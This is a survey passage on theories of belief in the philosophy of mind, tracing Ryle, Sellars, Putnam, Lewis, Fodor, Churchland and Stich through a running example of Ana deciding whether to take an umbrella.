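According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, philosophers have generally taken Ryle to be replacing Descartes's picture with behaviourism, as he predicted they would. This reading has some basis, since he wrote that in describing people's minds we describe how they conduct parts of their "predominantly public behaviour".

But Ryle did not try to describe that behaviour in the language of physics. As Crawford points out, Ryle's analyses are full of mental words, and he accepted that physics, chemistry and physiology alone cannot describe thinking, feeling and acting on purpose. His analysis of believing that the ice is thin, for example, includes imagining disasters and having certain feelings. He also counted silent mental arithmetic as a performance, just as he did arithmetic on paper.

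Ryle compared a bird that is flying south with a bird that is migrating to show how a description can be more informative without reporting an additional process. The two birds need not differ physiologically, but we learn much more about a bird when we hear that it is migrating. In the same way, we learn more about Ana from "taking precautions against rain" than from any account of how her arm moved, although she is doing only one thing. Crawford still calls Ryle a logical behaviourist, but a non-reductive one, who tried to set out how mental words are connected to intelligent conduct without eliminating those words.

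### The missing desire

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each objected that no behaviour follows from a belief unless we add what the person wants and what else she believes. Ana takes the umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry. A farmer who expects the same rain, but wants to stand in it after a long drought, leaves his umbrella at home. Most philosophers now regard this objection as decisive against translating statements about belief into statements about behaviour.

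We might try to repair the earlier reduction sentence by adding a condition. T, U and B still stand for leaving with an umbrella to hand, taking it, and believing that it will rain. Let D(x) mean that x wants to stay dry:

(T(x) and D(x)) → (B(x) ↔ U(x))

This now gives the right result for the farmer, because it does not apply to him. But D is a mental term, so we owe a behavioural account of it as well. The natural one is:

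(T(x) and B(x)) → (D(x) ↔ U(x))

We can apply each sentence only if we already know whether the other's term applies. Suppose that Ana takes the umbrella. We can infer from the two sentences only that either she expects rain and wants to stay dry, or she does neither and took it for some other reason. If she leaves it behind, we can infer that at least one of the two is missing, but not which. The problem is made worse by the other conditions for taking the umbrella. She must also believe that umbrellas keep off rain, recognise the thing in the stand as an umbrella, and not want something else more, such as having both hands free.

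Stich concludes that behavioural definitions are either false or circular. He notes that physicists met the same problem. We might say that two objects have equal mass if they balance on a pair of scales, but the test fails if one is wood, the other is iron and a strong magnet is nearby. To rule that out, we have to say that equal forces act on the objects, and defining force in terms of tests brings mass back in. So a circle of this kind shows that we cannot replace such words one at a time with descriptions of observations, but it does not show that a word is empty or names something ghostly.

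The objection therefore refutes the claim that we can translate each sentence about belief into sentences about behaviour that contain no mental words. It does not refute Carnap's translations if they were supposed to end in physiology, but it does show that the first four items on Ana's list fail as a translation. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, counts it as a problem for Ryle too, because a full behaviourist analysis of one mental property seems to have to mention others. A Rylean can answer that Ryle never promised such an analysis. He compared his work to making a map for people who already know their way around, and work of this kind can show how mental concepts are connected without translating them into non-mental terms.

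If we explain belief partly by desire and desire partly by belief, as that answer does, we have not yet said what makes it true that a creature has either. A Rylean would have to say that Ana's dispositions, taken together, fit one combination of beliefs and desires better than any other, and then explain what "better" means.

### Pain without a wince

Putnam objected to this view using the case of pain in *Brains and Behavior*, the paper with the polio example. He presented it in 1961, and Crawford dates it to 1963. Putnam said that by then nobody defended full translation, but many philosophers still thought the meaning of "pain" guaranteed a weaker link to behavior, for example that people in pain normally wince or cry out.

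Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for ideological reasons never to wince, scream or sweat. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they mention it only in calm and pleasant voices. A behaviourist might reply that their children would still cry, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the community's language and sharing its code. Finally he imagined "super-super-spartans", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them might be thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on another minute, and that he must not disgrace his family.

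If this story is coherent, no statement about behaviour follows from "he is in pain", not even one qualified by "normally". Putnam considered the objection that nobody could test the story. He answered that we might detect waves from human brains and find a simple code that turned them into English sentences matching people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code worked on the silent sufferers, we would have good reason to think that they were in pain. We accept on similar grounds that there is cadmium in the sun, although we have heated cadmium only on Earth.

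Crawford observes that Carnap had conceded much of this in 1938. Carnap wrote that a person with strong self-control might suppress every outward symptom of anger, and that anger is not the same thing as angry movements, just as an electric charge is not the same thing as the attraction it produces. So Putnam's story refutes a view that some philosophers held, but Carnap did not hold it by then.

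A Rylean can still reply that the super-spartans would scream if they stopped caring about disgrace. This can be true even if none of them ever stops caring, just as glass can be brittle even if nobody ever strikes it. The disposition is not purely behavioural, since "caring" is a mental word, but Ryle did not require dispositions to be purely behavioural. He also counted silent speech among the things people do, and a sufferer who thinks about screaming does a lot of silent speaking. Nor did he claim that every mental word is dispositional. But this reply saves his account by giving feelings and silent thoughts a place in it, so it does not help anyone who hoped to explain mental life by what other people can see.

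The same story is harder to tell about belief. Suppose Ana believes it will rain but has resolved never to show it. She leaves her umbrella behind, leaves the washing out and tells everyone to expect sunshine. We can understand this if she silently thinks "it will rain", feels uneasy about the washing and would be surprised by a dry day. But Ryle included such things in the pattern. If we remove them too, so that the belief would never affect her thoughts, feelings or conduct, there is no hidden feeling like pain left to imagine. A philosopher who takes belief to be an inner state can still say that she has the belief, but Putnam's super-spartans don't support that claim, because we understand them by imagining what they feel.

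### Dispositions without translation

Philosophers who gave up translation could therefore still hold that believing is a pattern of dispositions. They could describe the pattern in whatever words they needed, including words for other beliefs, for desires and, in later versions, for conscious experience.

Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, explains the idea with a bank balance. A bank statement expresses a large set of connected dispositions, not the contents of containers inside the bank. The bank will honour your commitments up to a certain amount, charge you at a certain rate and dispense cash when you ask. It must keep track of all this somehow, but Dennett leaves that to the technicians. If belief is similar, two people with all the same dispositions must have the same beliefs, however differently their brains work, just as your balance is the same whether the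 bank keeps its records on paper or on a computer.

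## Belief as a theoretical posit, 1956 to 1980

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that when we say what someone is thinking, we already mean something that goes on inside them and leads to what they do. On his view, we are unlike the customers in Dennett's comparison with a bank, who can leave it to the technicians to know how the bank keeps track of a balance. Sellars had to explain how we could have learned to talk about what goes on inside people, since we learn words from others, who can point only to what everyone can see.

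In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, his 1956 London lectures, Sellars rejected two easier explanations of our concept of a thought. He argued that we cannot get the concept by noticing thoughts in ourselves, because we must already have it to notice something as a thought. He also rejected Ryle's view that talk of thoughts summarises dispositions to behave intelligently. He suspected that this was circular, because we fall back on talk of thinking when we try to explain what makes behaviour intelligent. He gave his own explanation as a story, which he called "anthropological science fiction".

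### The myth of Jones

Sellars imagined prehistoric people whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. It has words for "if" and "would", so they can say that the ice would break if someone stood on it. Sellars called this a Rylean language because its speakers can describe one another's dispositions but have no words for anything that happens inside a person.

He then gave them further resources in steps. They learn to discuss the meaning and truth of what people say aloud. They can say, for example, that a neighbour's words mean that it is raining and that what she said is false. They also begin to explain what they observe by supposing things they do not observe, in crude theories about why two objects that look alike behave differently.

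At this point a genius called Jones appears. He has noticed that his neighbours behave intelligently both when they think out loud and when they are silent. One hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, while another eats without a word. Jones proposes that in both cases something like speech takes place inside the man and causes him to eat. If he also speaks, the audible words are the end of a process that began with the inner speech.

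Jones carries meaning over from speech to inner speech. An inner episode can be about rain, and can be true or false, just as the sentence "it will rain" can. Jones calls these episodes thoughts. Like any theorist who works from a model, he adds a commentary on its limits. Inner speech makes no sound and involves no hidden movement of the tongue. It is also not the voice that some people seem to hear in their heads, since Jones has no concept of a mental image.

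Jones teaches the theory to the others. If Tom sees Dick look at the clouds and move his bedding under cover, Tom can now say "Dick is thinking that it will rain", and Dick can say it of himself on the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking, and usually be right, without observing his own behaviour, so he can use a theory for explaining other people to report his own thoughts.

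Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged that the myth of Jones had influenced theories of mind and knowledge more than any other philosophical science fiction of the period. The story is invented, but Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates it as the conditional claim that people with certain resources would acquire our concept of a thought if they learned a certain theory and had a certain training. If that is true, someone could acquire the concept without first finding thoughts by looking inward.

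It would also follow that talk of inner episodes need not be a category-mistake. Sellars agreed with Ryle that we should not treat the inflammability of wood as a hidden burning. But some hidden episodes are real, such as the collisions of molecules in air that seems still. Sellars held that thoughts are in people the way these collisions are in a gas, not the way a ghost is in a machine.

Jones's thoughts are episodes, which begin and end, but Ana's belief that it will rain is a standing state. She may have it at three in the morning without any inner utterance about rain. To account for her belief, Jones would have to add that a person can be in a lasting state that produces such utterances when the occasion arises. He would posit this state for the same kind of reason he posited thoughts, because it explains what people do.

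### What "theoretical" means

Sellars thought it "most misleading" even to call the concept of thinking a theoretical concept, let alone to conclude from the story that thoughts are theoretical entities and therefore less real than rocks. "Theoretical" is a good word for how Jones first knows of thoughts, which is only by inference. After his training, Dick can report a thought without inferring it, but what he reports is the same sort of thing that was inferred before.

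David Lewis, an American philosopher who took up Sellars's story, applied the same idea to science. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he wrote that theoretical entities are things we know of, for the present, "in a special way", and not a special category of things. One of his examples was the dark companions of stars. Astronomers inferred their existence from the motion of the stars they could see, but a dark companion is an ordinary lump of matter.

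Calling a belief a posit therefore describes how we know of it and leaves open what it consists of. Jones has no opinion about that. Sellars imagined chemists who developed a successful theory before anyone had noticed electricity or magnetism, and who later found that some of the things they had posited were electromagnetic. In his view, thoughts might similarly turn out to be events in the cortex.

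Jones's theory also depends on public speech that already has meaning. Thoughts cause speech, as when Dick's thought that it will rain leads him to say so. But Jones understands what it is for a thought to be about rain only because he understands what it is for a sentence to be about rain.

For Sellars, the meaning of a sentence is more than a fact about what causes people to utter it. Saying that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining implies that Germans say it in much the same circumstances in which English speakers say "It is raining". Sellars accepted this implication but denied that the statement about meaning is shorthand for it. He compared trying to analyse knowledge entirely into facts about behaviour or experience with trying to define moral words in non-moral terms. A German who says "Es regnet" on a dry day has said something false, which is possible only if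 there is a right way to use the words. In Jones's training there is also a right and a wrong way to report thoughts, since Dick learns to report his from people who are entitled to correct him.

Modelling thought on speech makes it hard to say whether animals think. Sellars noted that his account is compatible with the view that people acquire the ability to think only as they learn to speak. But we also say that a dog thinks its owner is at the door. Either we are speaking loosely, or the model applies to creatures that have never spoken and someone has to explain how.

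### The octopus and the machine table

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls Sellars's theory of thinking "proto-functionalist". Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the part it plays in the creature that has it. Putnam arrived at this view by thinking about computing machines. In *Minds and Machines* (1960), he argued that the traditional puzzles about mind and body also arise for computing systems. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), he proposed a hypothesis about what pain is.

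The hypothesis relies on the idea of a machine table, which lists what a machine does, and which state it goes into next, for every combination of a state and an input. Here is the table for a very simple device that behaves a little like Ana:

| State | Forecast of rain | Forecast of sun | Leaving the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | goes into B | stays in A | leaves the umbrella, stays in A |
| B | stays in B | goes into A | takes the umbrella with probability 0.8, stays in B |

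We cannot tell from the table what A and B consist of. B might be a closed switch, a raised lever or a pattern of activity in nerve cells. Being in B means being in whatever condition plays the role the table gives B. Putnam called such a state a functional state.

On Putnam's hypothesis, an organism that can feel pain has a much richer table. The organism must have something like a ranking of outcomes by preference, something like an ability to learn from experience, and sense organs that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when it receives those signals, which represent a condition it ranks as very bad. Putnam added that no organism capable of pain is made up of parts that each have this kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism in pain.

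The main rival was the identity theory, according to which pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that this requires a single such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He conceded that evolution might have produced one, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure even though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. But identity theorists made the same claim about every mental state, so their theory is false if even one state, such as hunger, has different physical bases in an octopus and a dog.

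Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical states can fill its role. Putnam had no physiological evidence that hunger is multiply realisable, but he thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one mental state is. He reasoned that we call an animal hungry or thirsty because of how it behaves, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. This was a sensible prediction about future science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many have found the identity theory chauvinistic about species, but that some philosophers now think it more inclusive than functionalists assumed.

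Putnam wrote about pain and hunger, but his argument seems at least as strong for belief. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, seems to have beliefs regardless of his chemistry.

A functional state is not a disposition to behave, either. Putnam described two animals with severed motor nerves, only one of which has working pain fibres. Neither will move, whatever happens to it, but only one feels pain. Suppose Ana and a neighbour are completely paralysed, and Ana hears a forecast of rain while the neighbour hears a forecast of sun. Their dispositions to outward behaviour are identical, unless we count what they would do after surgery, but it is natural to say they have different beliefs. Ryle could point to their different silent thoughts, but Putnam could say they are in different functional states even when neither is thinking about the weather.

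However, the device in the table can be in only one state at a time. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of functionalism, in which a mental state is a state of the whole machine. But Ana believes at the same time that it will rain, that the bus leaves at eight and that she has a head. We need a way to describe the many states a person can be in at once.

### Four platitudes about Ana

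Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, provided one by applying his general method for defining scientific terms to everyday psychology. He began by collecting platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. A platitude, for Lewis, is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. Four are enough for Ana:

1. Hearing a forecast of rain tends to make people believe that it will rain.
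2. Having been cold and wet tends to make people want to stay dry.
3. People who believe that it will rain and want to stay dry tend to take an umbrella when they leave the house.
4. People who believe that it will rain and want to answer honestly tend to say "It will rain" when someone asks about the weather.

There are three mental terms here, and we can turn them into names of states. Let *b* be believing that it will rain, *d* wanting to stay dry, and *h* wanting to answer honestly. Lewis called the terms that a theory introduces its T-terms and all the others O-terms. The O-terms, such as "forecast" and "umbrella", are just the words we understood already, and they need not describe observations. If we join the four platitudes into one long sentence, we can write it as:

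T[b, d, h]

The next step is to replace the names with variables:

T[x, y, z]

In words: hearing a forecast of rain tends to cause x; having been cold and wet tends to cause y; x and y together tend to cause people to take an umbrella when they leave the house; and x and z together tend to cause them to say "It will rain" when asked. This is not yet a statement, because "x", "y" and "z" do not name anything. We make it one by binding the variables, which means putting "there are states x, y and z such that" in front:

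∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words, but everything that follows from the platitudes about forecasts, umbrellas and answers also follows from it.

Three states realise the theory if T[x, y, z] is true of them. Lewis defined each mental term by its place in the one set of states that realises the theory. The definition of the belief is:

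b = ιx ∃y ∃z ∀u ∀v ∀w (T[u, v, w] ↔ (u = x ∧ v = y ∧ w = z))

Here "ιx" means "the x such that". So *b* is the state which, together with some y and z, realises the theory when no other three states do. The definitions of *d* and *h* are the same except that they pick out y and z.

Ana believes that it will rain if and only if she is in state *b*. Tuesday evening's forecast puts her in *b*, and she can still be in it at three in the morning, when she is neither leaving the house nor answering questions. On Wednesday she takes the umbrella because she is in both *b* and *d*. The farmer who wants to stand in the rain is in *b* but not in *d*. When Ana tells her brother to expect sunshine, it is probably because she is not in *h*.

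Because Lewis defined all the terms together, he avoided the circularity between belief and desire that had made behavioural definitions fail. The definition of *b* has a variable where the platitudes had "want". Simultaneous equations are similar: we cannot find x from either x + y = 10 or x − y = 4 without knowing y, but the two equations together give x = 7 and y = 3. Ana's brother still cannot tell from the missing umbrella alone what she believes and what she wants, but this is now only a problem about evidence, because Lewis has defined belief and desire.

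Lewis proposed in a footnote that we treat belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The theory then does not need a separate term for each of the endlessly many things people can believe, and its platitudes can be general. For example, someone who wants *p* to be true, and believes that doing A will make it true, tends to do A. This covers both taking an umbrella to stay dry and bringing in the washing to keep it dry. It is the rule we lacked for continuing the list of tests for Ana's belief. The rule contains the word "believes", but this is no longer a problem, because Lewis goes on to replace the word with a variable.

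### Who killed Mr Body?

Lewis introduced the method with a story about a murder in a country house. A detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On the night of the murder, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The detective never explains the names "X", "Y" and "Z", but everyone can follow him. He could equally have begun "There are three people such that", which would have turned his story into its Ramsey sentence.

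Suppose his audience then learns that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did. They must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This follows from the facts they have learned and from what the names meant in the story; it is not a hypothesis they adopt to keep down the number of suspects. X was Plum all along, not a special, theoretical sort of person.

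Lewis thought that physiologists would one day allow us to draw the same kind of conclusion about the mind:

- The belief that it will rain is the state that occupies a certain causal role (by definition).
- Neural state N is the state that occupies that role (by physiology).
- So the belief that it will rain is neural state N.

Lewis held that scientists deduce identifications, such as that of light with electromagnetic radiation, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. On the usual view, scientists make these identifications because they simplify their theories.

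If no three people did anything like what the detective described, his story is false and "X" names nobody. Lewis thought that "X" would also name nobody if two different trios fitted the story, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. But he did not want a small mistake in the story to leave "X" naming nobody. If Y went to the attic at 11:37, and not at the time the detective gave, the story as told is true of no one, but Y is still Peacock. For mental terms he therefore suggested requiring only that most of the platitudes be true, so any three of our four would be enough.

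In practice we would need far more than four platitudes, because too many sets of states could satisfy so short a list. Each platitude we add makes it less likely that several sets fit the theory, but more likely that none does.

### Role and realiser

Putnam and Lewis agreed that causes and effects are what matter in identifying a mental state, but they disagreed about whether its name refers to a role or to the role's occupant. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and its occupant, or realiser, is the state that has them. Similarly, "the goalkeeper" refers to a role in "the goalkeeper may handle the ball" and to the role's present occupant in "the goalkeeper has broken her wrist".

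On a view like Putnam's, to believe that it will rain is to have some state or other that plays the role, while on Lewis's view the belief is the state that plays it. Suppose that neural state N plays the role in human beings and a different state plays it in Rudolfo. For Putnam, Ana and Rudolfo are in the same mental state. For Lewis, the belief is N in Ana and something else in Rudolfo, and they are alike in that each has a state that plays the role. Lewis allowed that an identification might hold only for one species, or even one person, so he could accept the argument from the octopus and remain an identity theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* presents this as a way of reconciling the motives for the two theories. Lewis later described himself in *Reduction of Mind* as a realist and a reductive materialist.

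The choice affects whether beliefs cause behaviour. If Ana's belief is N, and N set off the signals that moved her arm, then her belief caused her to take the umbrella as plainly as a virus causes a fever. If her belief is instead the property of having some state that tends to produce such behaviour, it is less clear that the property causes anything beyond what N causes. Putnam held that a functional state explains behaviour, and this may be enough for psychology. Ana and Rudolfo can also share a functional state, and psychologists need something shared if they hope for laws that hold across species.

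Lewis's version also shows how a belief can explain an action without any mention of a law. Many philosophers of science thought that a proper explanation must include a law, but "Ana took the umbrella because she believed that it would rain and wanted to stay dry" seems to include only facts about Ana. Lewis answered that the laws are implicit. These facts can hold only if some of Ana's states occupy the roles of belief and desire, and a state can do that only if it is connected with behaviour in a lawful way. Ryle had treated an ascription of belief as a licence to draw inferences, with no state underlying it, but Lewis held that the licence is valid only if there is such a state.

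### Whose psychology supplies the roles?

Putnam expected psychologists to discover the roles by building and testing models of organisms. Lewis took them from platitudes because he wanted to define everyday words, and he thought their meanings must be common knowledge among the people who use them. If psychologists found that anxious people give more weight to forecasts of rain, a follower of Putnam could include this in the role that defines belief. Lewis would count it as a discovery about a state that the platitudes had already picked out.

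Lewis called Sellars's story that someone invented everyday psychology a myth, but he suggested that it was "a good myth". He meant that our mental words mean just what they would mean if the story were true. If so, it is true by definition that either there are no mental states or most of the platitudes about them are true. Either all the mental terms refer to something or none of them do, and some philosophers later argued that none do.

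Lewis admitted that he had not tested his suggestion. His only evidence was that many philosophers had found some form of behaviourism plausible, as they might if the platitudes were true by definition. This is weak evidence about how non-philosophers use the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) objects that Lewis simply assumed that common sense identifies mental states by their causal roles, and described the platitudes accordingly. That assumption is an empirical claim about what people commonly think, and his own intuitions are a poor guide to it.

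In 1980 Adam Morton gave the name "theory theory" to the view that folk psychology is a theory, partly to remind people that this view is itself a theory and might be wrong. The name now covers the claim that people predict one another by applying general principles they have learned or inherited. Lewis did not need this claim. He could be right about what "believes" means even if Ana's brother predicts what she will do by imagining himself in her place, and he could be wrong even if her brother applies such principles.

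### Definitions that require something inside

Lewis's method looks like the constructions Russell recommended, since it replaces a doubtful term with words we already understand. We could then stop using the word "believes". Lewis allowed people to call this an elimination of theoretical terms if they insisted, but he preferred to call it a vindication.

But Russell wanted to avoid positing anything behind the appearances, whereas Lewis's definition of belief names something only if there is something behind the behaviour. The average tax bill may be one that nobody paid, but if we define Ana's belief as the occupant of a role, something must occupy that role, and it must have been among the causes of her taking the umbrella. In Reichenbach's terms, Lewis defined an illatum, but with the sort of explicit definition that suits an abstractum. Lewis wrote that if a theory is true, "whatever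 exists according to the theory really does exist".

Two beings could therefore behave alike and differ in belief. An engineer in another town could, for example, use radio to control a doll that looks like Ana, hearing whatever reaches its microphones and making it do and say what Ana would. When rain is forecast, the state that leads the doll to take an umbrella is in the engineer, so no state of the doll itself occupies the role of belief. Lewis's definition implies that the doll believes nothing, as most people would say, whereas a definition that mentioned only outward behaviour would make it a believer.

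But Lewis asked only for a state in Ana "of whatever sort" with the right causes and effects. The state need not be in one place in her brain or resemble a sentence. If belief is a single state that relates her to many propositions, her belief that it will rain need not even be separate from her belief that the washing will get wet. Both might depend on one very complicated condition of her whole brain. Anyone who thinks that each belief is a distinct inner thing that can act on its own needs a further argument.

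## Realists and eliminativists about inner beliefs, 1975 to 1990

Jerry Fodor supplied such an argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He claimed that we think in inner sentences, and that to believe it will rain is to have a sentence with that meaning stored in the brain in the right way. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that there are no beliefs. Both took beliefs to be things posited by a theory, which research might vindicate or refute. In terms of Lewis's murder story, Fodor expected scientists to find the conspirators, while Churchland expected them to find that nobody had done anything like what the detective described. Dennett looked for a position between the two, on which beliefs are patterns in what people do.

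### Sentences in the head

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor stated his view as two claims. The first says what a belief is:

O believes that P if and only if there is an inner sentence M such that M means that P, and O bears relation R to M.

R consists in how the brain uses the sentence. Philosophers often picture this as the brain keeping some sentences in a "belief box" and others in a "desire box". Ana and the farmer both have "it will rain" in their belief boxes, and the farmer also has it in his desire box. Fodor's second claim is that thinking is a causal process in which inner sentences produce other inner sentences.

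Fodor thought that these mental sentences are in an innate language of thought, not in English. He argued that a child has to be able to represent what a word might mean before she can learn it, so she cannot do all her thinking in the language she is learning. A dog might also have a language of thought. This removes a difficulty that Sellars left by modelling thought on speech, which was how to explain thought in animals that cannot speak.

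In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich (1983) made sense of the seemingly absurd idea of sentences in the brain by imagining a tiny screen in his own head, covered with English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they would have nothing to do with his beliefs. They might instead match his beliefs, so that "there is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and disappears when it leaves. Even then, the screen might be only a record if removing it made no difference to what he thought or did. But the sentences would function as beliefs if a device scanned "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and added "Sven loves pasta", and failed to do so when someone covered up the second sentence. Brains contain no screens, but nerve cells might store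 sentences in a code of their own, just as a cassette tape stores sentences that nobody can see by looking at it.

The scanning device also shows why the view attracted Fodor. It reacts only to the shapes of the sentences, as a computer does, but if it is well designed, it writes only what follows from what it has read. A purely mechanical process can therefore also be reasoning, and Fodor thought no rival theory explained how.

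Fodor still had to say what makes an inner sentence be about rain. In 1987 he proposed, roughly, that an inner word means *horse* if horses cause us to use it, and if other things, such as a cow on a dark night, cause us to use it only because horses do. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, concludes that Fodor never adequately explained how his theory accounts for the meaning of an attitude.

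### Success, productivity and systematicity

Fodor's main reason for thinking that beliefs exist was that we predict people so well by ascribing beliefs to them. In his example, a stranger telephones from Arizona and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will take. From these few words, Fodor can predict that the stranger will be at an airport thousands of miles away several days later. Nobody could make that prediction by applying physics to the stranger's body.

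Amir Horowitz, writing in Studia Semiotyczne, divides the argument into three premises: folk psychology predicts extremely well, beliefs are among its posits, and the posits of a theory that predicts extremely well are real. He rejects the last premise on the grounds that a theory's success supports only the parts that produce its predictions. If we say Ana believes that the washing will get wet if it rains, we ascribe to her belief a content, which concerns rain and washing, and a structure, "if p then q". In his view, states with the right structure would reason as we expect even if they were not about anything. The argument would then support Fodor's inner sentences but not the claim that they have meaning. It is not clear that this objection succeeds, since Ana's brother relies on her belief being about rain when he predicts that she will take an umbrella rather than sunglasses. Horowitz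 would have to say that the prediction depends only on how an inner symbol is connected to umbrellas.

Beliefs could exist without resembling sentences. Fodor argued that they do resemble sentences, and he appealed to the number of thoughts we can have. With ten names and five verbs such as "teases" and "fears", we can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 simple sentences. Someone who can think all 500 thoughts either has 500 unrelated abilities or has fifteen inner words and a way of combining them. If we add "believes that", there is no longest sentence, since Ana may believe that her brother believes that she believes that it will rain. Fodor called this feature of thought "productivity". The obvious objection is that a person can think only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime.

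Another argument does not depend on large numbers. Anyone who can think that Ana is teasing her brother can also think that her brother is teasing Ana. We never meet people who can think only one of the two, although a tourist with a phrasebook may be able to say only one. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn emphasized this connection in 1988 and called it systematicity. If thoughts are sentences, it is easy to explain, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. A theory that treats each thought as a whole without parts has to assume the connection separately.

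These two arguments are about which thoughts a person can have, and they do not show that Ana stores a separate sentence for each belief. Her brain might store what she has learned in some other form and put together "it will rain" when she needs it. Researchers still disagree about how much people store as separate beliefs.

### A theory that might be false

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, began by comparing folk psychology with physics. A physical law may hold for any numbers that we put into it:

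If x has mass m and a net force f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.

Folk psychology has laws that hold for any proposition:

If x hopes that p and discovers that p, then x is pleased that p.

If the farmer hopes that it will rain on Wednesday and then discovers that it will, he is pleased. Churchland concluded, much as in Sellars's story, that we know about other minds by the same sort of inference that supports any theory. Ana cannot refute the eliminativist by looking inward, because she reports her own belief in terms of a theory she has learned. She may be as wrong as the people who looked up at night and saw the heavens turning around them.

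Churchland then listed what folk psychology leaves unexplained, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the purpose of sleep, and how someone catches a ball on the run. He thought learning was the worst case. Folk psychology describes learning as storing and rearranging beliefs, but an infant has to learn how to do this, and cannot learn it by the same method. Fodor could reply that infants are born with a language of thought.

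The theory also has a poor history. Churchland thought that we use essentially the same folk psychology as the ancient Greeks and are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people with it. The main change is that people no longer believe the wind can be angry or the moon jealous, and now apply such words literally only to humans and the higher animals. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have begun to form a single account of what humans are. Churchland saw no place in that account for states that we identify by propositions.

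The list of failures is weak evidence against folk psychology, because a theory is no worse for leaving unexplained what lies outside its subject. Churchland himself admitted that these failures did not yet show folk psychology to be false. The charge of stagnation is also doubtful, since psychologists had built on the idea of belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that almost all models of memory for propositions up to that time, except those of the behaviourists, fitted the everyday picture of separate stored beliefs. Researchers could use one such model, a network of labelled links between concepts, to predict how quickly and accurately people would answer questions. Folk psychology's poor fit with neuroscience is a more serious objection, but in 1981 Churchland had to argue from what neuroscience might become.

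His argument also needs folk psychology to be a theory. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argued that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. As Gall explains their distinction, it can refer to the platitudes about the mind that people would accept, or to a body of information in the brain that enables them to predict one another. On Lewis's definition, there would be no beliefs if most of the platitudes were false, even if Ana's brother has no such information in his brain.

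### Mrs T and President McKinley

Later in his 1983 book, Stich used a different kind of example to argue against belief. Mrs T was an old woman who had lost much of her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she answered that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to accept that she still believed he had been assassinated. Yet the inner sentence that caused her answer may have been the same one she had had since her youth, although she had lost the other beliefs connected with it.

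Stich concluded that we say someone believes it is raining when their inner state is similar enough to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining." How similar it must be depends on the situation and our interests. He proposed that cognitive scientists, who want exact laws, should classify inner states by their shape and their causes and effects, and leave out what they are about. Science might then still use Fodor's inner sentences, but they would not be beliefs. Stich may have asked too much of scientific concepts, since biologists have discovered a great deal about species without always being able to say where one ends and another begins.

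### Planets and phlogiston

Beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were false. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. Chemists, however, decided that there was no phlogiston, although they could have said that phlogiston was really oxygen and that earlier chemists had misdescribed it. Ramsey and colleagues found no general rule for telling such cases apart. The decision depends on whether the new theory contains anything sufficiently like the old posit, which they accepted is a "judgment call".

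Connectionist models consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued only that if certain models of this kind are right about human memory, there are no beliefs. They thought it too early to say whether the models were right. They expected critics of connectionism such as Fodor to welcome the conditional, since anyone who is sure that there are beliefs can use it to argue that the models are wrong.

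Their argument starts from a feature of folk psychology that they called propositional modularity. On the everyday view, beliefs are discrete, have meaning, and separately cause behaviour and other beliefs. They are discrete in that we can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Meaning matters because we generalise about people according to what they believe. Psychologists assumed, for instance, that people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will probably remember it, however much they differ in other ways.

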